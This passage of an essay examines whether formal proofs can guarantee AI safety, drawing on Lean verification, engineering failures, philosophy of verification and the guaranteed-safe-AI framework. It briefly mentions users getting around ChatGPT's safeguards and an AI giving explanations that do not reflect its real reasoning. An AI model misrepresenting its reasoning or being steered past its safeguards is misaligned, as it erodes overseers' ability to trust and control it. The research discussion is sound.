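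To rule out a kernel bug, the communities exported the raw proof as data that couldn't run code and gave it to several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. An attack like Kumar's would have had to get past every checker.

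Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work from Alpöge's original archive. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that every file compiled, that the kernel accepted them all on a second pass, and that nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on. He also scanned the source for unproved assumptions. Anthropic's researchers posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, and all six checkers he ran on it accepted it.

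Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the copy of Mathlib in use was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. His run used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string bug that Trail of Bits found. The bug did no harm, because the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a proof that used the bug would have depended on a fourth.

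All of this shows that the code proves Mathlib's statement. Whether Mathlib's statement is the Riemann hypothesis is a separate question, and here people had to read. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which assigns a complex number to every complex number s except 1. The zeros of the function control how the primes are spread out. Some of them, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have long been understood, and the hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* reproduces Mathlib's version, which has five parts:

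| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s isn't −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s isn't 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

A reader can check the details one at a time. The third part has n + 1 because ℕ starts at 0, which is also what made the line about Fermat wrong. The fourth part is needed because the zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every point.

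The remaining part to check is the definition of `riemannZeta`. The formula for the zeta function, 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, works only when the real part of s is greater than 1. Elsewhere the function is the formula's analytic continuation, its one possible smooth extension. If Mathlib had used the formula everywhere, the statement would have been false, because Lean gives an infinite sum the value 0 when it doesn't converge. The function would then have a spurious zero at s = 1/4, for example, where the true value is about −0.81. The extended Riemann hypothesis, a close relative, does have this problem because Mathlib still defines its functions by the sum alone. Google DeepMind leaves that hypothesis out of its collection for now, since the obvious way to write it is provably false.

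Readers can check the definition of `riemannZeta` without reading it. Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the familiar sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is complex-differentiable everywhere except at 1. A standard theorem of complex analysis shows that only one function has both properties. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), Loeffler and Stoll, who wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, also used this theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a nineteenth-century result. They probably could not have done so with a badly wrong definition.

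So within a day a specialist could be confident about what had been proved, without understanding why it was true. Understanding has come more slowly. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, still a draft, runs to 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it doesn't prove.

### What "harm" lacks

Reading the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis was enough to check its meaning because it was short and used definitions already tested in other theorems. Mathematicians had also agreed on what the hypothesis was long before anybody wrote it in Lean, so readers had something to compare the Lean version with.

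Harm can also be defined briefly, for example by saying that an action harms somebody if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose two machines each put a lethal dose of poison in the same cup, and somebody drinks it. The victim would have died even if one of the machines had done nothing, so by this definition neither machine harmed anyone. Almost everybody would call that a mistake, and one can try to fix the definition. But by the same definition, a new bakery that takes half the customers of the one next door harms that bakery's owner. People disagree about whether that is harm, so this case can't show that the definition is wrong, as a failed test can for a definition of the zeta function.

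There is also no theorem that singles out one definition of harm, as there is for the zeta function. Many definitions could agree on every case people have considered but differ on the next, as "count red" and "count cubes" did. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, check machine-written safety rules for syntax and consistency, but rival definitions of harm could all pass such checks.

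Finally, "worse off" and "person" need designations, and new technology keeps producing cases that nobody had in mind when choosing those designations, whereas no discovery will add a number to the complex plane. When "density" turned out to have three readings, mathematicians could define each one exactly and work on them separately without choosing among them. But a machine instructed to avoid harm has to act on one reading of "harm" at a time, so somebody has to choose that reading.

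## What failed in each case, and whether a proof could have caught it

In all the cases so far, the formal definitions kept their meaning. A pound-second was the same quantity before and after NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, and the discovery of the nucleus didn't change what "bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms" means. Something around the definition failed instead, usually the designation. Somebody had made a plain mistake if only one repair was correct, but the concept had splintered if several repairs were reasonable and somebody had to choose among them.

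| Case | Was the designation right at first? | What changed | Kind of failure | Could a proof have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond maximizer | Yes, in the physics of 1900 | Atoms turned out to have parts | Splintering: carbon-14 may or may not count | No |
| Newtonian total mass | Yes, at everyday speeds | Relativity replaced Newtonian mechanics | Splintering: three successors | No |
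| QACI | Nobody knows | Nothing yet | Splintering, if there are several reasonable counterfactuals | No |
| Attainable utility | Yes, in typical situations | The agent built a subagent | Mistake: the formula doesn't track power | Only with a separate definition of power |
| A320 at Warsaw | Yes, in normal landings | A fast, banked landing | Splintering: three meanings of "on the ground" | The false assumption, but not the choice |
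| Mars Polar Lander | No | Nothing | Mistake: the flag needed resetting | Yes, from the 40-metre rule |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | No | Nothing | Mistake: pounds for newtons | Yes, with units in the file |
| Flight 143 | Yes, for the older aircraft | The 767 used kilograms | Mistake: 1.77 for 0.8 | Only with a check on the density of fuel |
| WPA2 | The model left out key installation | Nothing | Mistake: the counter restarted | Yes, in a fuller model |
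| Erdős problem 124 | Disputed | Nothing | Ambiguity: two versions from the start | No |
| Collatz "disproof" | Yes | Nothing | Mistake: a missing check in Lean's kernel | Yes, with a proof about the kernel |

Proofs could have caught most of the mistakes but could not have settled any of the splintering. A proof compares one statement with another, so it reveals a conflict only if somebody has already put the right answer in one of them. The engineers of Mars Polar Lander had done this by writing system requirements that ruled out any use of sensor data above 40 metres. An attempt to prove that the code obeyed this rule would have failed at the stored flag. Nobody had chosen a right answer about carbon-14, so no document contained one.

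A proof could have exposed only part of the problem at Warsaw. To prove that the reversers would deploy whenever the aircraft was on the ground, an engineer would have had to state the assumption that both struts are then compressed, and a colleague could have objected. But no proof could have determined how much weight on the wheels should count as having landed.

Verified software can run into splintering too. Leftpad is a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length, and programmers have proved many versions of it correct. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* reports a critic's finding that most of these versions seem to have a bug. The Lean version puts too few dashes in front of a Hebrew letter that carries several marks. A reader sees one character, but Unicode, the standard that gives each character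 a number, can represent the letter and its marks separately. "Length" could therefore mean the number of stored codes, the number of characters a reader sees, or the width on the screen, which usually agree in plain English text.

On the narrow reading of the question, the hope that mathematical goals keep their meaning is justified, because a formal definition doesn't splinter. On the wide reading it isn't, because people use formal terms as stand-ins for things they want in the world, and a stand-in can splinter as the word "honour" did. In his footnote, Armstrong treated "the concept splintered" and "the correlation broke" as equivalent descriptions, but we can usually tell them apart by counting the reasonable repairs.

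### The moon over Greenland

Better engineering would have prevented many of these failures. However, two philosophers argued in the 1980s that proof cannot fully close the gap between formal terms and the world, no matter how careful the engineers are.

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who assessed the threat didn't believe the report, partly because Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) thought that a proof that the system was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

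Smith argues that every program relies on a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. For example, a traffic light that detects cars by their metal may fail to detect a bicycle. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to its model, but nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world. A proof of correctness shows only that two formal texts, the program and the specification, agree, which Smith would rather call "relative consistency".

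Suppose we specify that a factoring program, given C, must produce A and B such that A × B = C. We prove that the program does this, give it 14, and get 1 and 14. If we add that neither factor may be 1, it could return −1 and −14. Smith's other example is a contract for refrigerators. We might ask for a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees and a volume of half a cubic metre, but forget to say that the refrigerator must not fling projectiles when opened. The contract could also rule out a good refrigerator because a customer had put a running toaster inside it.

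The factoring specification needs only one more repair, a rule that both factors are greater than 1, to match what people mean (though no program can then meet it for a prime such as 13). Repairs to the refrigerator contract could never be finished, because what people want from a refrigerator depends on circumstances that nobody has thought of yet.

Smith claims that every abstraction does some violence to its subject. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, gives a good reply: leaving things out need not distort what remains. A model aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles the real one only in some ways. But someone who counts five oranges in a bowl describes a real feature of the bowl, and arithmetic then gives exact knowledge about it. The count still depends on a rule for what counts as an orange, and a clementine would be a borderline case.

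Ladkin also proposes conditional specifications, which state that if the operators do what their own specification requires, the system and its surroundings will meet certain conditions. Such a statement can be fully rigorous even when it involves people. Engineers at Thule could have proved that every alarm means missiles if nothing but missiles reflects the radar in this way. That conditional would still have been true when the rising moon set off the alarm, because the moon's reflection made its assumption false.

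Smith saw no reason to believe that a proof would have revealed the problem with the moon. He is probably right about a proof that the program meets its specification. But a derivation that started from the requirement that the alarm sound only when missiles are coming would have had to include the assumption about reflections explicitly, and an astronomer who read it might have thought of the moon. Smith himself says that trying to construct a proof often exposes mistakes that the finished proof doesn't identify.

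The two Mars missions don't fit well with a later claim by Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." The orbiter's interface specification correctly required newton-seconds, and the lander's system requirements contained the rule that would have saved it. In both cases, a proof that started from the correct requirement could have helped.

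### Whether a proof can be about a machine

The philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith. In *Program verification* (1988) he argued that we can prove things about algorithms, because they are logical structures, but not about programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

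The journal that published the paper received an angry response. Rapaport (2012), in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, lists 14 letters from 1989 alone, the first with ten signatories, including Leveson. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, sorts the more careful replies. Bevier, Young and a different Smith wrote that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and that anyone who denies such descriptions are useful must also deny that physics is possible. They saw verification as a science that makes accurate predictions about computers. Dobson and Randell accepted that nobody can prove that a program will execute correctly, but held that a proof is evidence that it will, because the proof rules out certain kinds of error.

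Jon Barwise, a logician, thought that these replies conceded too much. A proof about a program is applied mathematics. It gives certainty about a mathematical model of the computer, and we can trust the result only as far as the model fits the machine. Barwise calls confusing the model with the machine the Fallacy of Identification. Computers fit their models unusually well because people built them to. The people who use a computer and the place where it runs are harder to model. Barwise writes that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires.

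A dispute over a quotation shows how easily people confuse a program's physical surroundings with a mathematical model of them. Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, wrote in 1969 that one can deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". Barwise's article left out those four words, and the mathematician Richard Dudley complained. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a model of them. Fetzer was right if Hoare meant the surroundings, but if Hoare meant the model, verification is possible and only as useful as the model is accurate.

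Thirty years later, Ladkin (2019) returned to the argument in *Fetzer* and gave a short refutation. Every program, including one running on a real machine, meets a specification that is true whatever happens, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that nobody can ever verify a running program. But such a specification requires nothing of the machine, so the useful question is which requirements one can prove a physical machine will meet. Ladkin's better examples are calculations in pure mathematics, and for those he adds the condition that the chip behaves as specified.

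Lawrence Paulson, who co-wrote one of the 1989 letters, now thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes that verification makes testing unnecessary. That seems fair because, as Paulson (2025) points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, E = mc² is a theorem too. Fetzer was right that no proof can guarantee what a physical chip will do. But none of the failures in the table happened because a chip departed from its instructions, and several came from the gap that worried Smith.

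### What structure alone can pick out

For an airliner or a radar station, an informal rule links terms to the world, and engineers can inspect that rule. QACI was meant to work without such a rule, so its mathematical structure alone has to pick out our world. An argument from 1928 explains why this is difficult.

Bertrand Russell had claimed that we can know the structure of the world beyond our perceptions but nothing else about it. Two collections have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that a relation holds in the first collection exactly where its counterpart holds in the second. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, give an example with three objects and a relation that holds between these pairs:

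(1, 2), (2, 3), (1, 3)

Three people of different heights have this structure if the relation is "taller than", and so do three books at different prices if it is "more expensive than".

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, noticed that the objects don't need anything like height or price. Take a teapot, a shoe and the Moon, and let R hold between the teapot and the shoe, the shoe and the Moon, and the teapot and the Moon. In logic any set of ordered pairs is a relation, so R is a relation with the structure above. Any three objects have 6 relations with this structure, one for each order in which we could list them. Knowing that some relation gives a collection this structure therefore tells us only that it has three members. By the same reasoning, Russell's account would let us know only how many things are in the unperceived world.

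If someone tells a machine to give three objects this structure without specifying the relation, the machine has nothing to do, because any three objects already have that structure.

Newman anticipated the reply that R is artificial and only real relations should count. He takes four events, named a, α, β and γ, and an artificial-looking relation that holds between a and each of the others. This relation is the same as "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which is real, though trivial. Russell would then need to say that only important relations count, and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world.

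Some philosophers still accept something close to that and count only natural properties, such as mass or charge. Others, including Melia and Saatsi, prefer to add phrases like "it is physically necessary that" to the description. Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that this works only if one also restricts which properties count.

A purely mathematical goal can use this reply only if it has a mathematical test for naturalness. QACI's test is program length. Many pairs of programs can locate the file in a world-state, just as many relations can order the teapot, the shoe and the Moon. QACI gives more weight to the shorter programs. But no theorem guarantees that the shortest programs pick out the file on the user's disk and not an odd pattern somewhere else, because that depends on what our universe is like.

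Newman himself suggested a second reply to his objection. If we directly know one relation, such as two events happening next to each other, claims about the structure of that relation tell us something. This is how people can talk about "the box in front of me". (*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception*, from 2013, argues that Newman's objection can be extended to all causal theories of perception, so even this reply is open to dispute.) A formula has no such contact with its surroundings. If its author adds a symbol for "next to", that symbol needs a designation like any other. The AI that evaluates the formula does have contact with the world through its hardware, but then the hardware partly determines what the goal refers to.

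The third reply is to fix the meaning of the observable terms and leave the rest to structure. Frigg and Votsis start from the statement that if something is a radium atom and decays, a nearby Geiger counter clicks. If we fix only "click", this becomes the statement that there are two properties such that, if anything has both, a Geiger counter clicks. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) explains that such a statement is true exactly when some model with the right number of unobserved objects gets all the observations right. Fixing "click" would therefore give a definite meaning to a goal about clicks but not to a goal about radium. AIXI-atomic was in this position, since it predicted its camera images correctly while its goal referred to diamonds in an imaginary outer universe.

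Newman's conclusion depends on reading Russell as saying only that some relation has the structure. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, points out that on another reading we know the structure of the actual relations between things, though not which thing is which, and that this is far from trivial. Knowing which creatures a term applies to also rules out many meanings. In an example that Frigg and Votsis take from Quine, every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. A list of these creatures rules out "has a pharynx" as the term's meaning, because flatworms have a pharynx but no heart. But the list fits "has a heart" and "has a kidney" equally well. If bioengineers made an animal with only one of the two organs, only one of these meanings would apply to it, and the term would split as "count red" did.

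*Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* (Smithson, 2017) reports a common complaint that replies to Newman abandon the spirit of structuralism. That is a problem for a philosopher who wants to defend Russell, but somebody designing a goal can treat the replies as options and add a measure of naturalness, a physical connection or some observable terms. Newman's objection shows that mathematics alone can't guarantee that QACI picks out the right world. It doesn't show that QACI would pick out the wrong one.

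### A theorem about harm

A recent argument uses information theory to show that no specification can capture harm completely. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, treats the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless as a random quantity O. Its entropy, H(O), measures in bits how uncertain we are about O before we consult the specification I. The mutual information, I(O; I), measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is that for any ground truth external to the specification,

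I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty about harm always remains. The proof sketch has two premises:

1. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
2. A perfect specification would need I(O; I) = H(O), which means that it would fully determine O.

The second premise follows from the definition of mutual information. The first assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. Suppose a program records the result of a fair coin toss in the next room. The coin is external to the program, but the record contains the full 1 bit of information about it, so the two sides are equal.

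The original theorem also fails when nothing is harmful, because H(O) is then zero and mutual information can't be negative. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, excludes this case by requiring H(O) > 0, and derives the result from externality and the data processing inequality. Under that inequality, processing data can't add information about its source, but it doesn't have to lose any. The coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so it meets the new requirement and still refutes the theorem.

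Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. Suppose a system labels every harmful action safe and every safe action harmful. Anyone who knew the labels were swapped could recover the truth from its answers, so its mutual information is as high as possible and its score is a perfect 1. This is Newman's problem again, because the measure depends only on the pattern of the labels and not on what they mean.

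The most useful part of the paper is Young's idea of semantic entropy, or uncertainty about what a word means. In the paper's example, a medical system must choose between treating one patient with severe injuries and five with moderate ones. "Minimise harm" could mean minimising the worst harm to anyone or minimising the total. If people split evenly between these readings, the semantic entropy is 1 bit, and the instruction doesn't settle the choice. A hospital can settle it by adopting a rule, but people who prefer the other reading will say the rule captures the wrong concept, and the rule may not settle every later case. These difficulties are real, but they don't follow from the theorem.

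Young would respond to the gap with hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach regardless of its software. This replaces "harm" with quantities that are much easier to measure, as Jackson advised. It is then a domain assumption that a machine within those limits can't hurt anyone, and whether that holds will be different for a robot arm and for a system that only sends messages.

### Closed specifications

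Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a specification becomes dangerous when it is closed, meaning that the process it governs no longer leads to any revision of it. Formality doesn't determine this, because a list of principles in plain English can be closed and a formula can stay open to revision. Spizzirri thinks closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, but not for autonomous systems that change the world in which they work. The argument has three premises.

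The first is David Hume's point that facts alone never entail what ought to be. A person who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice looks the same. This is a good reason to be careful about learning values from behaviour, but it applies equally to an open specification, because the new data that would prompt a revision are also facts about behaviour.

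The second premise comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he is right, any utility function that ranks all outcomes misrepresents those values. A formal specification can avoid this by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked, as Spizzirri acknowledges, but the system must still choose when it acts. An open system must also choose, so revision doesn't remove this difficulty either.

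The third premise is that any fixed encoding of values will fail to fit situations that the system itself creates. Spizzirri's examples are plain cases of splintering. Designers train a system to be transparent, which at the time means giving clear explanations. Later the system can give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, so "transparency" could mean either clarity or accuracy. "Consent" splits in a similar way when users approve actions only because the system has won their trust.

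This premise does concern closure, and it supports the conclusion far better than the other two. But the word "any" is too strong. A limit on the force of a robot arm may work well in new situations, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which a concept is sure to carry over. Spizzirri also concedes that the three premises together don't prove that every closed specification must fail.

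Several cases support the emphasis on revision. The programmers of the next Mars lander fixed the touchdown flag with one added line, and Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report that isolated it. Both repairs came after somebody noticed a failure, and people outside the system decided what counted as a failure. A system that influences its own revisions is riskier. If users approve whatever a trusted assistant suggests, their approval will also shape the next version of the rule about consent.

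### Putting the link inside the model

If the trouble lies in the link between the model and the world, one answer is to include that link in the model by formally describing the sensors, surroundings and users. Some proposals for provably safe AI depend on this approach. The figures from Warsaw show one of its advantages.

Suppose the A320's engineers had added lift to their model. For both struts to compress, the wings could carry at most 46.3 of the aircraft's 58.9 tonnes, a point the investigators expected it to reach at 136 knots. Scaling that figure by the square of the airspeed gives the lift at the 151.5 knots of the first contact:

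46.3 × (151.5 ÷ 136)² ≈ 57.5 tonnes

which leaves about 1.4 tonnes on the wheels. An engineer who tried to prove that the reversers deploy whenever the aircraft is on the ground would have found this counterexample before anyone flew the aircraft: tyres on the runway, almost no weight on them, and the reversers locked.

The larger model replaces the vague term "on the ground" with a load in tonnes, which instruments can measure reliably. But "load" and "airspeed" need designations of their own, and the calculation assumes a constant angle and a steady descent (at Warsaw, the bank and the force of the landing compressed the right strut anyway). The model also doesn't determine whether an aircraft with 1.4 tonnes on its wheels should count as landed. Jackson, writing about verifying software that controls physical things, calls any formal description of the physical world "inevitably imperfect",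 though he thinks verification tools can help with the difficulties.

One could also add a formal relation, "stands for", between the model's terms and the things they refer to. But within the model this is just another relation between objects, so Newman's argument applies to it too. Each addition can move the informal rule to a place where people are less likely to get it wrong, but can't remove the need for such a rule.

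The remaining link, between the model and reality, has to be tested in the world. Smith points out that a simulation can't test it, because a simulation only tests a program against the model. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions are all verified, still run tests. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they test the proof's assumptions, the code's speed and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface to other programs is the one they intended.

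Smith also mentions a planned American missile-defence system that would have needed at least ten million lines of code and that nobody could have tested in real use without a nuclear war. A QACI system would pose a similar problem. The AI outputs a single action and then halts, so it would already have acted by the time anyone could see whether the formula had found the right user.

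## Proposals to guarantee safe AI by proof

QACI would give an AI a formal goal to pursue. Mathematics has a smaller role in a better-known family of proposals. Developers could build the AI however they like, without understanding how it works, but its outputs would take effect only after a separate program had verified that they stay within formal limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls this "guaranteed safe AI". Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity.

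They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their model is civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

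### World model, safety specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the output meets the safety specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the notation used for the zoo turnstile:

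world model, AI's output ⊢ safety specification

Jackson and Zave used "specification" for a condition on the machine's behaviour, but a safety specification in these proposals describes effects in the world, so in their terms it is a requirement written in formal language. The world model supplies the domain assumptions. In the zoo example, an AI might propose the turnstile's control program, and the safety specification might be that entries never exceed payments. The guarantee would then hold only relative to a world model in which the damper works.

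Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 and safety specifications from 0 to 7:

| Grade | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The verdicts of human judges |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets |
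| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks interpret some of the terms |
| 5 | None needed, because the proof covers every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties |
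| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context |

The grades rank approaches by how much safety they would give if they worked, regardless of how likely they are to work. One system can also combine grades, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of its interactions with people.

A grade 4 safety specification contains a learned designation. For example, it might require that a robot never touch a person above a certain speed, where a neural network identifies what is a person. If the network labels someone in a carnival costume as furniture, the proof remains valid, because "person" in the proof means whatever the network labels as one.

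Nobody can model human behaviour accurately in a form that others can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should instead list what people might do, without probabilities, and that the proof should cover everything on the list. Jackson and Zave treated zoo visitors in much the same way. They stated how soon one push on the barrier could follow another, but didn't predict when anyone would push it. This approach works well if the list is complete, but Jackson and Zave's list didn't include climbing over the barrier.

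The framework's proponents acknowledge that safety specifications are hard to write. They call harm a vague predicate, with borderline cases that people dispute. They also warn of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop tracking it when an AI optimises for the measure. They therefore want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. For example, an AI can completely satisfy "make at least a kilogram of diamond", but not "make as much diamond as possible".

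### Why the fit matters more than the proof

Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε when the world model and the safety specification fit the situation. Let δ be the probability that they don't fit. In the worst case every misfit causes harm, so

P(harm) ≤ (1 − δ) × ε + δ × 1 ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, almost all of the total comes from δ:

| | ε | δ | Upper limit on harm |
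|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| Proof made 1,000 times tighter | 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| Chance of a misfit halved | 1 in a million | 0.5% | 0.5001% |

This is an upper limit, and many misfits will be harmless. A backup system that prevents harm in nine misfits out of ten would lower the limit to about 0.1%, which helps far more than any improvement to the proof.

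Dalrymple and colleagues calculate in a footnote that if the world model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, which is one reason to prefer short periods of operation with a fresh verification before each. The calculation covers only errors in the world model. Even if the AI were certain to meet its specification, the specification might not describe what people want.

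*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) concerns AI-made designs that must pass an automatic gate before engineers use them. Tan calls the remaining error the specification-fidelity residual, γ, and defines it as the probability that a design admitted by the gate satisfies the formal version of the requirement but not the requirement itself. If the gate's verifier is sound, every admitted design satisfies the formal version, so γ accounts for all the bad designs that get through. When the formal version is "safe according to this world model", γ also includes errors in the model and is the part of δ that does damage.

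Tan's example is a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing. An AI wrote a program that generates the spar's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The checks covered only the geometry, and the decision about whether it was adequate was left to an engineer in a separate step.

A perfectly sound gate can still make results worse. Suppose it admits a fraction a of the AI's designs, engineers working without AI would have got a fraction q of those same cases wrong, and the rejected cases go to a process as good as the old one. Tan proves that the share of good results then changes by

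a × (q − γ)

With a = 80%, q = 3% and γ = 1%, this is a gain of 1.6 percentage points. But if the gate admits mostly easy cases, which engineers get wrong only 0.5% of the time, the gain becomes a loss of 0.4 points.

Tan says that γ may be impossible to estimate exactly, and that formal approval of a specification doesn't make it zero. By a standard statistical formula, 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% requires 299 independent cases without an error. For a rate below one in a million, it requires about 3 million such cases. People would have to judge each case against the real requirement. Future cases would also have to resemble past ones, and an ontology shift undermines that resemblance.

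The residual δ is also undefined unless the requirement has a yes-or-no answer in every case. Suppose a planning AI approves 1,000 new shops, 50 of which take customers from a neighbour, under a safety specification that ignores competition. The specification fails to fit 5% of the cases if losing customers to a competitor counts as harm, and none if it doesn't. δ has no single value until somebody chooses between these readings, even with more data about the shops.

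### Two critics

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues in effect that δ is large and will stay large, because proofs apply to systems of symbols, and biology and social life have no complete symbolic description. JPL's engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but it didn't guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

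The main dispute is over DNA synthesisers, machines that make DNA to order. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict whether a new virus would harm people is to simulate it in a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation of a body would also need starting data that no one could supply. Google researchers needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes.

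Dalrymple and colleagues include machines that can't make certain known pathogens in their list of easy early targets. They also propose a broader check, and one of their worked examples is an AI that verifies whether a sequence's "risk of harmful applications" stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection applies to this broader proposal. A reader called the objection a straw man because they thought the proposal covered only the machines.

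Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a similar case in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one method among several, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. He has three main objections:

- Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Treating them as exact real numbers would simplify the proof but make it irrelevant, because computers round. (In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 isn't exactly 0.3.)
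- A world model moves the problem without solving it, since somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time directly on what might go wrong.
- Verified software tools can't replace general AI. They won't match machine learning at what it does best, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action to take and passing the answer to a robot.

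### What the defenders reply

The framework answers the objection about parameters well, because the verifier checks the AI's output and the AI itself can remain a black box. It may take an enormous search to find a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, but a small program can check the proof. Defenders add that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. Bridge builders likewise keep to designs that their equations cover.

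A second reply is that we know physics well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that effects such as quantum gravity seem irrelevant to present AI systems, and that a specification can require a system to stay within conditions where current theories are accurate. Sceptics answer that knowing the laws isn't the same as being able to calculate with them, since nobody predicts how water freezes from particle physics alone. But a proof doesn't always need a simulation. The energy of a weight on a frictionless spring is constant, so

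½mv² + ½kx² = E, and therefore |x| ≤ √(2E/k)

A weight on a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and a total energy of 1 joule never moves more than 10 cm from its resting point, however long it swings. Proofs of this kind can cover a machine's behaviour for all time, which no simulation could run long enough to check.

But better physics improves only the world model. An AI with a perfect account of every particle would still need to know which arrangements of particles count as harm. Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer could learn everything about neutrons without learning whether its programmers wanted carbon-14 to count as diamond material.

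Defenders also say that guarantees can be useful even when the model is imperfect, as in cryptography and aircraft control. Dickson would call the results estimates, but in practice the two sides nearly agree here. Engineers trust a calculation about a bridge because δ is small, and it is small because they have watched many similar bridges for a long time. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than people.

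Dalrymple and colleagues make two more general arguments about the complexity of the world. First, every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That's true, and explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to hold. Second, if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a dangerous AI needs to find only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the verifier might accept.

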